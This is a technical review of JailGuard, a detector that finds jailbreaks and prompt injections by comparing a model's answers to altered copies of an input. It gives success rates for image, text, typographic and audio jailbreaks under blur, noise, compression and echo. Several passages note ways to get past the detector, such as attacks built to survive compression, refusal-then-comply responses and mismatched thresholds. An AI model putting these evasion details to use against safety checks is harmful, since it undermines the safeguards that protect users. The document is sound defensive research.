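Each image was paired with about 1,200 text prompts chosen to provoke toxic continuations, and an automatic classifier rated the outputs for toxicity. Even with a harmless image, it rated 34.8% of outputs toxic, so an attack has failed completely when the share returns to about that figure.

| Largest change to any pixel | No denoising | Noise level 0.25 | Noise level 0.5 | Noise level 0.75 |
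|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| No limit | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

DiffPure's middle noise level returned all four images to within three points of the harmless baseline. The images made with no limit on pixel changes lost their effect as readily as the others, so a tight limit cannot be the only reason these images are brittle. The other two noise levels were less reliable, and the image with the smallest changes kept about 80% of its effect after light denoising. Qi and colleagues do not explain this pattern. Each row of results seems to describe a single optimised image, so the differences between rows may not mean much. Qi and colleagues also warn that an attack designed around DiffPure might get past it.

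Changes that take less computation give mixed results. In *Seeing No Evil* (April 2026), two optimised attacks jailbroke the open model Qwen-VL in 61% and 92% of cases when the attack images were left unaltered. Both had low success rates after JPEG compression or blur. Resizing and cropping weakened the attacks noticeably, while success rates stayed relatively high after mild noise and moderate colour shifts.

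*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) gives finer-grained measurements for a different attack, in which images steer a computer-using agent towards an option the attacker prefers. In one test setting, the attack worked 93.3% of the time on unaltered images. Noise with a standard deviation of 2/255 lowered this to 83.5%, noise of 4/255 to 50.7%, and a light blur to 25.1%. The strongest noise in *Seeing No Evil* was slightly stronger than 4/255 but left success relatively high, so how much noise an attack can withstand evidently depends on the attack and the model.

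The same paper points out that blur and JPEG compression also alter individual pixels by far more than the attacker was allowed to. They are slight changes only in the sense that a person still sees the same picture. If "slight" referred to pixel values, the premise would be considerably weaker, because the changes that reliably break optimised images are large by that measure.

Some optimised images still work after they are altered. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), images made with an existing method called M-Attack succeeded 38% of the time after JPEG compression and 35% after Gaussian blur, averaged over four models.

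The clearest counter-example is *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which used a diffusion model to make images that disrupt models controlling robots. After the harshest JPEG compression tested, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time on one model and 100% on the other. It succeeded at least 98% of the time when the images had reduced colour depth or added noise. Clean images registered as successes 23% and 14% of the time, which is too low to explain these results.

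These are not jailbreaks, and a robot's controller may be easier to disrupt than a chatbot's refusal training. The result still shows that an optimised image doesn't necessarily fail when it is slightly altered. The attack may survive alteration because it is "unrestricted", meaning it isn't limited to tiny pixel edits.

### Harmless inputs change too

The method also assumes that answers to harmless inputs stay consistent when those inputs are slightly changed. SmoothLLM's loss of accuracy gives a rough idea of how well this holds for text. With 5% of characters altered and 20 copies, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Altering the same share of characters was enough to halve the success of GCG suffixes. The changes therefore affected attacks much more than harmless inputs, though a loss of about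 six points is not trivial for a product that people use all day.

For images the gap is narrower. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) to harmless images and tested three open models. The score column shows results on MM-Vet, a broad test of answering questions about pictures. The toxicity column shows results on the kind of test Qi and colleagues ran.

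| Model | MM-Vet score, clean | MM-Vet score, noisy | Toxic outputs, clean | Toxic outputs, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.0 | 31.3 | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 26.7 | 24.0 | 34.8% | 44.1% |

An average score understates how many answers changed, because answers that change from wrong to right offset those that change from right to wrong. A consistency check would detect both kinds of change.

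Plain noise raised MiniGPT-4's toxic output by 9.3 points, about half of the 18.8 points that Qi and colleagues gained on the same model with their weakest optimised image. Noise can therefore weaken a model's safety training by itself, so a noisy variant is not a neutral copy of the input.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to training without noisy images. When they fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 on noisy images together with safety examples, noise barely changed its toxic output (16.0% with clean images, 16.5% with noisy ones) or its MM-Vet score (26.9 clean, 27.3 noisy). How attacks compare with harmless inputs when both are altered therefore depends on the protected model as well as the attack, and a developer can make the comparison more favourable through training.

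### Failing on another model is a different weakness

An attack can also fail on a model other than the one it was built for. People sometimes call this fragility too, but it is independent of failure caused by altering the input, since here the input stays the same and only the model changes.

Qi and colleagues measured transfer by optimising images on one open model and using them on another. The figures are the share of toxic outputs for the most successful image for each pair of models.

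| Images optimised on | Used on MiniGPT-4 | Used on InstructBLIP | Used on LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2% | 57.5% | 17.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4% | 61.3% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA | 44.8% | 46.5% | 52.3% |

Images optimised on MiniGPT-4 worked almost as well on InstructBLIP as InstructBLIP's own did. Both models are built on Vicuna. Few of the attacks transferred to the version of LLaVA tested, which is built on Llama 2. Yet all four MiniGPT-4 images lost their effect on MiniGPT-4 itself after denoising at the middle level, so an image that transfers well between models can still fail when it is altered.

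*Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025) shows a similar transfer pattern with a stronger attack. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, its images optimised on InstructBLIP drew harmful answers from MiniGPT-4 in 61.2% of cases but from LLaVA in only 14.8%. LLaVA's rate with harmless images was already between 0% and 16.9%, depending on the automatic judge used.

Poor transfer between models means that fewer working attacks reach a detector. It is not evidence that those attacks will fail when the detector alters them, because the detector queries the same model they already work on.

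### Attacks that rely on meaning

Typographic attacks should survive any change that leaves their text readable. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested this on four models using harmful requests written as small text in an image. On unaltered images, the attacks succeeded 6.0% of the time against GPT-4o and 43.4% against Qwen3-VL.

| Change to the image | GPT-4o | Claude | Mistral | Qwen3-VL |
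|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey background | 8.1% | 17.0% | 76.0% | 44.0% |
| Random noise | 5.1% | 16.6% | 74.4% | 41.8% |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

Moderate blur did little to reduce the attacks' success, though it would probably have made an optimised image much less effective. Only heavy blur cut success sharply, presumably because the models could no longer read the request, and even then Qwen3-VL answered more than half as often as before. Heavy blur would also make the text in a harmless photo of a receipt or street sign unreadable, so a changed response would not by itself show that an input was an attack.

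Some attacks work because of a simple change to the request. In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) converted harmful requests into pictures and speech without any optimisation. FigStep-Pro, a variant of FigStep that splits the dangerous words across separate parts of the picture, succeeded up to 89% of the time against Llama 4 models on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When a speech synthesiser read the same kind of question aloud, the audio version of GPT-4o complied 25% of the time, and this rose to 74% when the researchers added an echo to the recording.

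An alteration can turn a refusal into compliance as well as the reverse. The evidence for this comes from echoes added to audio and noise added to MiniGPT-4's input images. A consistency check might still flag such an input, since the answers would disagree, but the disagreement would not come from the attack being brittle.

Role-play attacks fall somewhere in between. Zhang and colleagues count crafted templates among the causes of brittleness, but a template written in plain language doesn't depend on its exact characters. The closest evidence comes from PAIR, which kept half of its success on two of the four models. In Visual-RolePlay, a mild blur leaves the dangerous character recognisable, so there is little reason to expect the attack to fail often.

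### How strongly the premise holds for each family

There is good evidence that optimised text suffixes fail when slightly changed. Changing a tenth of the characters defeats most of them on the two models that Robey and colleagues examined closely, and only modestly reduces performance on harmless prompts. However, both the models and the suffixes date from 2023.

There is moderate evidence that jailbreak images relying on optimised pixels fail when slightly changed, but the result depends on the change. Blur, JPEG compression and denoising at a suitable strength usually remove most of the effect, whereas faint noise and colour shifts often don't. Almost all of this evidence comes from attacks that weren't designed to evade a check. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* reports that including compression in the optimisation raised its agent attack's success rate under JPEG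 from 22.6% to 41.3%.

Typographic attacks still work after any alteration mild enough to leave an ordinary document readable. Persuasive and role-play prompts are more fragile than typographic attacks but less fragile than optimised suffixes, and their fragility varies widely from model to model. Zhang and colleagues' claim about all attack methods is therefore too broad. A detector that only blurred images would miss typographic requests, and one that only added faint noise would also miss many optimised images, so detection depends heavily on which mutators are used.

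## Making the variants: how JailGuard changes images and text

Such a detector needs alterations that break attacks without disrupting harmless inputs. JailGuard is useful for studying how to choose them because its developers ran 18 mutators separately on the same data.

*A Mutation-Based Method for Multi-Modal Jailbreaking Attack Detection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, first posted in December 2023) introduced JailGuard with 19 mutators and 304 test inputs. The version published in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* in December 2025 has ten image mutators, eight text mutators and 11,000 test inputs. It also covers prompt injection, in which text planted in the input, such as a line in a CV that a hiring program reads, makes the model carry out the attacker's task.

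### Between the user and the model

Programs built on a language model usually prepare the user's input, send it to the model and do something with the answer, such as displaying it or sending an email. JailGuard runs between the first two steps. It makes eight variants of the input, has the protected model answer each one, and compares the answers. Inputs that pass go to the model as normal. Zhang and colleagues describe this as detection before the query stage, though the model has already answered the eight variants by then. The user never sees those answers.

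Zhang and colleagues recommend using the protected model to answer the variants. A much weaker model would give erratic answers to complicated prompts and so cause false alarms. A stronger model may improve detection. On 100 attacks, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o improved it by 2% to 13%, depending on the mutator. However, they had selected these attacks for working on GPT-3.5, so GPT-4o may refuse more of them. Part of the gain may therefore come from JailGuard's rule for inputs whose variants are all refused. The test included no harmless inputs, so the effect on false alarms is unknown.

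### Ten ways to alter a picture

Geometric mutators rearrange the contents of an image. Horizontal Flip and Vertical Flip mirror it, Random Rotation turns it by up to 180 degrees and cuts off whatever falls outside the original frame, and Crop and Resize takes out a random part and scales it to a random size. These changes preserve colours and local detail, but they may disrupt attacks that depend on position or orientation, such as readable text. They also move an optimised pixel pattern away from where the attacker tuned it. Harmless inputs can be damaged too, since a horizontal flip swaps left and right and a crop can remove what the user asked about.

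The only region mutator, Random Mask, puts a small black patch at a random position and leaves everything else intact. Its effect on an attack depends on where the patch lands. The patch might cover a key word of a typographic request or only empty background.

Photometric mutators leave everything in place and change the pixel values:

- Gaussian Blur removes fine detail and keeps large shapes.
- Random Posterization reduces the number of bits per colour channel, as feature squeezing does, which can wipe out small pixel changes.
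- Colorjitter shifts brightness and hue, and Random Grayscale drops colour altogether. Both keep shapes and text, but they can spoil the answer to a question about colour.
- Random Solarization inverts every pixel brighter than a random cutoff. Outlines in a photo survive. Black text on a white page mostly doesn't, because the white turns black and the letters stay black.

The set contains neither JPEG compression nor added noise.

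Zhang and colleagues tested each mutator on 400 attacks and 600 harmless inputs, with MiniGPT-4 as the protected model. Half of the attacks used optimised pixels, and half wrote the request as text in the image. The last column below can be calculated from the other three.

| Mutator | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal Flip | 79.60% | 72.90% | 78.00% | 19.3% |
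| Vertical Flip | 81.00% | 74.42% | 80.00% | 18.3% |
| Random Rotation | 80.20% | 74.28% | 77.25% | 17.8% |
| Crop and Resize | 77.80% | 72.14% | 72.50% | 18.7% |
| Random Mask | 78.80% | 71.66% | 77.75% | 20.5% |
| Random Solarization | 77.70% | 69.71% | 78.25% | 22.7% |
| Random Grayscale | 81.10% | 76.18% | 76.75% | 16.0% |
| Gaussian Blur | 79.50% | 73.49% | 76.25% | 18.3% |
| Colorjitter | 76.90% | 69.07% | 76.50% | 22.8% |
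| Random Posterization | 79.30% | 73.37% | 75.75% | 18.3% |

The best mutator classifies 42 more inputs per 1,000 correctly than the worst, but the ranking changed between tests. In the 2023 test, which had 160 image inputs and only optimised-pixel attacks, rotation and solarisation tied for first with 89.38% accuracy. In the later test, solarisation came second to last.

These ten operations perform surprisingly alike for how different they are. A flip only moves pixels around without changing their values, yet both flips caught slightly more attacks than blur did. This may be because much of the disagreement among responses comes from the model's own randomness. If an attack succeeds on six tries out of ten, eight answers to the identical image will include both a refusal and a harmful reply about 98% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report no control run with eight unaltered copies, so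 we don't know how much the mutators add.

### From characters to whole prompts

Four of the text mutators work on characters. Three of them act on each character with a probability of 0.5%. Random Replacement overwrites text with a six-character placeholder, Random Insertion inserts the placeholder, and Random Deletion deletes text. The fourth, Punctuation Insertion, adds punctuation marks in various places without changing the words. At the word level, Synonym Replacement swaps words for synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. At the sentence level, Translation translates the whole prompt into a randomly chosen language and back, which rewrites attack templates and tends to drop meaningless strings.

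When each character has the same chance of being altered, long prompts change far more than short ones. A 100-character question stays unchanged about 61% of the time, while a 2,000-character role-play prompt gets about ten changes. Jailbreak prompts are often long, so some of JailGuard's success on text may come from prompt length, and it may wrongly flag long harmless prompts more often than short ones.

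Zhang and colleagues found that attacks that got past the random mutators were often long role-play prompts that kept repeating a name or a rule. To target this repetition, Targeted Replacement and Targeted Insertion count how often each word occurs in the prompt, score each sentence by adding up its words' counts, and pick the three highest-scoring sentences. They alter characters in those sentences with a probability of 2.5%, five times the usual rate.

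In one role-play attack, an invented chatbot's name occurs 19 times and its fictional creator's name 8 times, so a sentence containing both scores at least 27. But because the score just adds up these counts, a long sentence full of common words also ranks high.

The text results cover 4,000 attacks and 6,000 harmless prompts, with GPT-3.5 as the protected model.

| Mutator | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Harmless inputs flagged |
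|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Replacement | 80.95% | 75.16% | 78.23% | 17.2% |
| Random Insertion | 81.31% | 80.59% | 70.18% | 11.3% |
| Random Deletion | 82.40% | 79.57% | 75.35% | 12.9% |
| Punctuation Insertion | 81.40% | 84.34% | 65.70% | 8.1% |
| Synonym Replacement | 75.21% | 65.77% | 79.30% | 27.5% |
| Translation | 80.93% | 72.84% | 83.43% | 20.7% |
| Targeted Replacement | 82.02% | 74.27% | 84.23% | 19.5% |
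| Targeted Insertion | 84.73% | 82.04% | 79.15% | 11.6% |

Targeting clearly helps insertion, raising recall by nine points with almost no extra false alarms. For replacement, it raises recall by six points but also raises the false alarm rate by about two points.

The 2023 version had one more text mutator, Rephrasing, which asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite the prompt while keeping its meaning. It scored best of the text mutators in a test on 144 prompts, with 85.42% accuracy and 91.67% recall. The journal version leaves it out of the mutators.

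### Too weak and too strong

JailGuard flags an input when any two answers differ by more than a threshold, so a single odd answer among eight can be enough. Suppose that each variant independently changes the outcome with probability $c$, and that one changed outcome triggers the flag. The chance of a flag is then

$$1 - (1 - c)^8.$$

The values of $c$ below are invented.

| Strength of the change | $c$ for an attack | $c$ for a harmless input | Attacks flagged | Harmless inputs flagged |
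|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 5% | 0.5% | 34% | 4% |
| Moderate | 30% | 2% | 94% | 15% |
| Drastic | 80% | 20% | almost 100% | 83% |

Most attacks still work on all eight copies when the change is slight. A drastic change breaks nearly every attack, but for most harmless questions it also changes at least one of the eight answers.

A user might photograph a letter from a landlord and ask when the rent is due. If the detector tilts the photo by two or three degrees, the model will read the same date every time, but a typographic attack will stay just as readable, so the detector will miss it. If the detector turns the photo by 90 degrees, the text runs vertically, and an upright A4 page that fills the frame loses about a seventh of its length at each end, where letters tend to have their date and signature. The model may then give the right date in one answer, give a wrong date in another,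 and report in a third that the page is unreadable, so the detector flags a harmless question.

JailGuard rotates each image by a random angle between 0 and 180 degrees. If all angles are equally likely, only one rotated copy in six is within 30 degrees of upright. Rotation still flagged fewer harmless images than any other mutator except Random Grayscale, probably because Zhang and colleagues drew the test set from the training data of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Those images are largely everyday photographs, whose subjects are recognizable even upside down. A service whose users upload receipts and forms would probably see more false alarms from rotation.

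The trade-off is clearer in the text results. Punctuation Insertion barely changes a long role-play template, and it has the lowest recall of the eight text methods. Synonym Replacement catches more attacks but flags over a quarter of harmless prompts, because synonyms rarely have exactly the same meaning. In one published example, it changed "story" to "fib".

### Mixing the mutators

No single mutator suits every attack, so by default JailGuard draws each variant's mutator at random from a pool of three. Zhang and colleagues used 70% of their data to search for the pools and sampling probabilities. They had stored the variants and answers from the single-mutator tests, so an optimisation program could test mixtures by drawing from the stored answers, without new queries.

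| Input | Mutator | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Random Rotation | 0.34 |
| Image | Gaussian Blur | 0.45 |
| Image | Random Posterization | 0.21 |
| Text | Punctuation Insertion | 0.24 |
| Text | Targeted Insertion | 0.52 |
| Text | Translation | 0.24 |

The image pool leaves out Random Grayscale and Vertical Flip, although both had higher accuracy than any of the three mutators in it. Among eight image variants, on average about three are rotated, three or four are blurred and one or two are posterised. Because the mutators are drawn at random, roughly one input in five gets no variant from at least one of the three.

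The mixture reached a recall of 88.25% on images, against 80.00% for the best single mutator. It also flagged 20.7% of harmless images, more than any of its three members did alone. According to Zhang and colleagues, most of its mistakes were on inputs that single mutators in the pool would have classified correctly. For example, a harmless photo may get consistent answers when all eight copies are blurred but inconsistent ones when some are blurred and others rotated. They estimate that a policy that avoided all such mistakes would be 98.20% accurate on images and 95.89% on text. This accuracy is unreachable in practice because the policy would have to know in advance which mutator would classify each input correctly.

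On text they also tried other mixtures, which shows how much the search matters:

| Text mixture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chosen pool, chosen probabilities | 86.14% |
| Chosen pool, random probabilities | 82.97% |
| Random choice among all text mutators | 82.31% |
| A different pool, chosen probabilities | 79.18% |

Targeted Insertion alone scored 84.73%, so an untuned mixture is worse than one good mutator. The tuned mixture beat Targeted Insertion by only 1.4 points, and even that margin is probably overstated, because Zhang and colleagues report results on the whole dataset, including the 70% on which they chose the pools, probabilities and threshold. They advise developers to tune all three again for their own model.

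### Variants of speech and audio

Zhang and colleagues leave audio to future work. They expect the comparison of answers to work there too, once there are mutators for audio. These would have to keep the words intelligible and, for questions about music or a speaker's mood, keep the sound recognisable. Research on speech recognisers offers candidates. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists compression, quantisation, smoothing and downsampling among the ways to treat a suspicious recording. It also describes a consistency check that compares the transcript of a whole recording with transcripts of its segments. A spoken version of Translation might transcribe the recording and have a synthetic voice read the transcript aloud, which would remove hidden noise but also the speaker's tone.

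Evidence on whether audio attacks are brittle is mixed. According to *SARSteer* (2025), altering the signal cut the success of one spoken attack on the open model Qwen2-Audio from 51.6% to about 25%. This was partly because the speech became harder to understand, which would affect harmless recordings too. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that full-strength noise reduction stopped adversarial audio that had passed through a loudspeaker and a microphone. The original file still worked 70% of the time, and milder noise reduction failed. *I am bad* (2025) found that no way of degrading the audio reliably weakened its optimised jailbreaks.

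Audio alterations can also cause jailbreaks, as the echo in Kumar and colleagues' test did. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models harmful requests read aloud, and the models gave unsafe answers 7.1% of the time. The figure rose to 22.3% when they tried several versions of each recording, with changes in tempo, pitch, noise or compression, and counted a success if any version drew an unsafe answer. This is a bigger problem for a purifier, which would show the user the answer to the altered recording, than for a detector, which doesn't show them the variants' answers.

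No one appears to have tested JailGuard's method on spoken jailbreaks in 2025 or 2026, and none of the defences that Feng and colleagues review detects attacks by comparing answers across altered recordings. *STEP* (2026) detects attacks on audio models by checking how stable their output is when the input is altered, but it is designed for classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker planted during training.

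## Measuring how far the responses diverge

After the protected model answers the eight variants, JailGuard uses the eight responses to decide whether the original input is a jailbreak. Two responses can mean the same thing in different words, so JailGuard first converts each response into numbers.

### From answers to a score

The conversion relies on spaCy, an open-source library for processing text, which stores a vector of 300 numbers for each word it knows. JailGuard averages the vectors of all the words in answer $i$ to get a single response vector $V_i$. It then computes the cosine similarity of every pair of answers, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they turn apart:

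$$S_{ij} = \frac{V_i \cdot V_j}{\lVert V_i \rVert\,\lVert V_j \rVert}.$$

With $N$ variants this gives a table of $N$ rows and $N$ columns, with 1s along the diagonal because every answer matches itself.

JailGuard could stop there and flag any input with a low similarity somewhere in the table. It compares whole rows instead. Row $i$ lists how similar answer $i$ is to each of the answers, and dividing the row by its sum makes it add up to 1, like a probability distribution:

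$$Q_i(k) = \frac{S_{ik}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} S_{im}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, then compares each pair of rows:

$$D_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} Q_i(k)\,\ln\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}.$$

The divergence between two rows is 0 when they are identical. JailGuard flags the input if any entry of the divergence matrix $D$ reaches the threshold $\theta$, which is 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images. Swapping the two rows usually changes the divergence, so a pair of rows triggers the flag if the larger of its two values reaches $\theta$.

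The formula requires every similarity to be positive, because the logarithm is otherwise undefined. Cosine similarity can be negative, but averages over ordinary English sentences rarely are.

Zhang and colleagues report divergences of 1.12 and 0.22 for two text attacks and 0.05 for an attack using an optimised image. A harmless request for code that displays a fake chat window produced divergences between 0.002 and 0.013, though some other detectors had blocked the request.

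### Worked cases with four variants

In this hypothetical example, a jailbreak works on three of four variants of an input, and the model refuses the fourth. The three harmful answers have a similarity of 0.95 to one another and 0.6 to the refusal.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Refusal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Answer B | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
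| Answer C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Refusal | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.8 |

Dividing by the sums turns the row for answer A into 0.286, 0.271, 0.271 and 0.171. The refusal's row becomes 0.214, 0.214, 0.214 and 0.357. The divergence of A's row from the refusal's is

$$0.286\ln\frac{0.286}{0.214} + 2\times 0.271\ln\frac{0.271}{0.214} + 0.171\ln\frac{0.171}{0.357} \approx 0.0822 + 0.1283 - 0.1258 \approx 0.085.$$

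In the other direction it is 0.099. Both are several times the threshold, so JailGuard flags the input.

For a harmless factual question, the model might give four answers with a similarity of 0.95 between each pair. The largest divergence is then about 0.0007, and the input passes.

JailGuard can flag a harmless open question, such as a request to suggest names for a group chat. The four answers might all differ, with a similarity of 0.7 for every pair. The divergence is then 0.035, which is high enough for JailGuard to flag the input. Zhang and colleagues name requests of this kind as the main cause of false alarms.

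When every pair has the same similarity $c$, two rows differ only in the two places where one of them has its 1 on the diagonal, and the score simplifies to

$$D = \frac{(1-c)\,\ln(1/c)}{1 + (N-1)\,c}.$$

### The same similarities with eight variants

The score has the number of variants $N$ in its denominator, so it shrinks as variants are added even if the answers are no more alike. The table gives the largest divergence with four and with eight variants for the same similarities.

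| Answers | Four variants | Eight variants |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal, the rest matching | 0.099 | 0.060 |
| All matching | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |
| All pairs at 0.7 | 0.035 | 0.018 |

The open-ended question now passes. Each row must sum to 1, so adding variants makes the entries smaller, and the gap between an answer's perfect match with itself and its weaker match with another answer has less effect on the score. With 32 variants, even a single refusal among matching answers would score only 0.017, which is below the threshold.

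A threshold therefore only suits the number of variants it was tuned for. Zhang and colleagues tuned theirs with eight and suggest four to six when computing resources are short. An operator who uses fewer variants but keeps the old threshold will get a stricter detector than intended. But more variants also give the model more chances to produce an odd answer, which raises scores, so the net effect has to be measured on real inputs.

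Under these formulas, with eight variants and the text threshold, if seven answers have a pairwise similarity of 0.95, JailGuard flags the input when the eighth answer's similarity to them falls below about 0.73. If every pair of answers is equally similar, it flags the input when that similarity falls below about 0.69.

### When the model refuses every variant

When all eight responses are refusals, their divergence is low, so JailGuard has a separate rule for this case. It searches each response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I apologize" and flags the input if every response contains one.

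The rule has little effect on harmless users, because if the model refuses a question all eight times, it would probably have refused it anyway.

The rule doesn't cover prompt injection. When an injection fails, the model does its original task, so its response needn't include an apology. If the mutators break an injection in all eight copies, the answers are consistent and none contains a refusal phrase, so JailGuard lets through an attack that works on the unaltered input. JailGuard would miss jailbreaks in the same way if the model declined by changing the subject.

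Leaving out the refusal rule would also make JailGuard look worse in comparisons. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* describes its reimplementation as mutation, response generation and a divergence check, and doesn't mention the rule. It adds that its results may underestimate JailGuard because the open model LLaVA sometimes refused harmful requests consistently. The rule would have counted those refusals as detections.

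### Choosing the threshold

Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.001 to 1 on the 70% of their data that they used for tuning. As the threshold rose, accuracy climbed steeply and then declined slowly. Text mutators usually did best between 0.01 and 0.05. Most of them stayed at around 80% accuracy from 0.01 to 0.1, so an operator who misses the best text threshold by a factor of two would lose little accuracy.

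Accuracy is more sensitive to the threshold for images. The best thresholds lay between 0.01 and 0.03, and for some mutators, including Random Mask, accuracy dropped sharply as the threshold rose and then improved again. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to a cluster of attacks that score in that range, where there are few harmless inputs. Accuracy recovers only if raising the threshold further lets through more harmless inputs than attacks, so many harmless images must score higher than that cluster. No single threshold therefore separates the two groups well with those mutators.

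Zhang and colleagues also tuned each default on a single model. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* reports JailGuard's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over five test sets, JailGuard scored 0.170 on LLaVA, 0.138 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.300 on CogVLM. On one test set, it scored 0.000 for two of the models, meaning it caught no attacks. This could happen because the threshold doesn't suit the new models or because the attacks work on every variant, and the F1 scores alone aren't enough to determine which.

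### Divergence against refusal words

A simpler detector would skip the vectors and look only for refusal phrases. Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with the divergence score on their text data, using the same variants for both. One keyword version checked a single response picked at random, and the other checked a response chosen by SmoothLLM's majority vote. They also tested the divergence score with SmoothLLM's character changes in place of JailGuard's mutators. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

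| Variants made by | Decision based on | Accuracy | Recall | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard's mixture | Divergence | 86.14% | 86.10% | 13.8% |
| JailGuard's mixture | Refusal words, majority vote | 73.82% | 41.80% | 4.8% |
| JailGuard's mixture | Refusal words, random response | 72.64% | 40.45% | 5.9% |
| SmoothLLM insertions | Divergence | 79.61% | 83.20% | 22.8% |
| SmoothLLM insertions | Refusal words, majority vote | 73.89% | 43.45% | 5.8% |
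| SmoothLLM swaps | Divergence | 72.32% | 84.48% | 35.8% |
| SmoothLLM swaps | Refusal words, majority vote | 74.33% | 44.98% | 6.1% |
| SmoothLLM patches | Divergence | 78.32% | 86.60% | 27.2% |
| SmoothLLM patches | Refusal words, majority vote | 72.53% | 40.98% | 6.4% |

Divergence roughly doubles recall however the variants are made, but it also raises the false alarm rate. The rate rises from 4.8% to 13.8% with JailGuard's own mixture and about sixfold with character swaps, where divergence lowers overall accuracy. Swapping a tenth of the characters damages harmless prompts too, and a sensitive score detects that damage.

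The gain for jailbreaks alone is probably smaller than the table suggests. Half of the 4,000 text attacks are prompt injections, and Zhang and colleagues found that these account for many of the attacks the keyword rules missed. If majority voting with refusal words caught no injections, its 41.80% recall would mean it caught about 84% of the jailbreaks. The true figure is presumably lower, since the rules likely caught some injections, but the ablation doesn't report recall separately for jailbreaks and injections.

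The comparison also changes two things at once. JailGuard measures divergence instead of looking for refusal keywords, and it can flag an input because of a single odd answer, which a majority vote would discard. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, SmoothLLM's swaps made a role-play jailbreak fail on only one of eight copies, so the majority vote let it through. A keyword rule that flagged any mixture of refusals and other answers would also have caught it. They report no test of such a rule, so some of the advantage they credit to divergence may come from dropping the majority vote.

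### What averaged word vectors miss

Averaging word vectors discards word order. "Open the door, do not wait" and "Wait, do not open the door" contain the same words, so their averages are identical and their similarity is 1, although they give opposite instructions. spaCy's documentation warns that two texts with the same words but different meanings can score as more similar than two texts that express the same meaning in different words.

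Word vectors reflect the contexts in which words appear. In an example from Applied Language Technology's online course page *Word embeddings in spaCy*, "snake" has a similarity of 0.39 to "dog" and 0.20 to "car". Opposites such as "safe" and "dangerous" often appear in the same contexts, so their vectors may be more similar than their meanings are.

Words outside the vocabulary get a vector of zeros. Including these zeros in an average doesn't change its direction, so two answers that differ only in an unfamiliar name or code score as identical.

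Long shared passages also hide differences between responses. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* describes an attack that makes the model open with a refusal and then comply. On one variant of the input the model only refused, and on another it refused at length and then gave the harmful answer. The divergence stayed low because the shared opening made up most of both averages.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the refusal takes up 60% of the longer response and the harmful part 40%, and that the two parts have vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.6. The similarity between the longer response and the plain refusal is then

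$$\frac{0.6 + 0.4\times 0.6}{\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.4^2 + 2\times 0.6\times 0.4\times 0.6}} \approx 0.93,$$

almost as high as for the matching answers in the worked cases. The refusal rule might have rescued JailGuard here, since both responses contain a refusal phrase, but only if the other six did as well.

Harmless inputs can be mistaken for attacks when the model's answers agree in substance but differ in wording. Zhang and colleagues asked a model whether Antarctica is at the North or the South Pole. Most variants of the question got the same plain sentence in reply, but one answer explained the difference between the Arctic and Antarctica instead. The divergence reached 0.11, more than twice the score of their example of an optimised-image attack.

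The detector would miss some attacks even if the vectors captured meaning perfectly, because the model's responses to the variants agree. Rethinking Jailbreak Detection gives the example of a request to predict personality from facial features, where the model willingly answered every variant shown.

### Other ways to score disagreement

Zhang and colleagues compared their default model for turning responses into vectors with two alternatives on 1,000 text inputs. Averaged over the eight text mutators, the default scored 81.70%, a larger spaCy model 81.90%, and BERT, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the surrounding words, 80.20%. They kept the default because it was the smallest and fastest.

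These results suggest that the choice matters little, but the alternatives all average word-level vectors over the whole answer, and none was trained to judge whether two passages say the same thing. A model trained to do that might handle the Antarctica answers better, though each comparison would take somewhat more compute.

They also replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the mean squared error between rows of the similarity table, without rescaling the rows first:

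$$D^{m}_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(S_{ik} - S_{jk}\big)^2.$$

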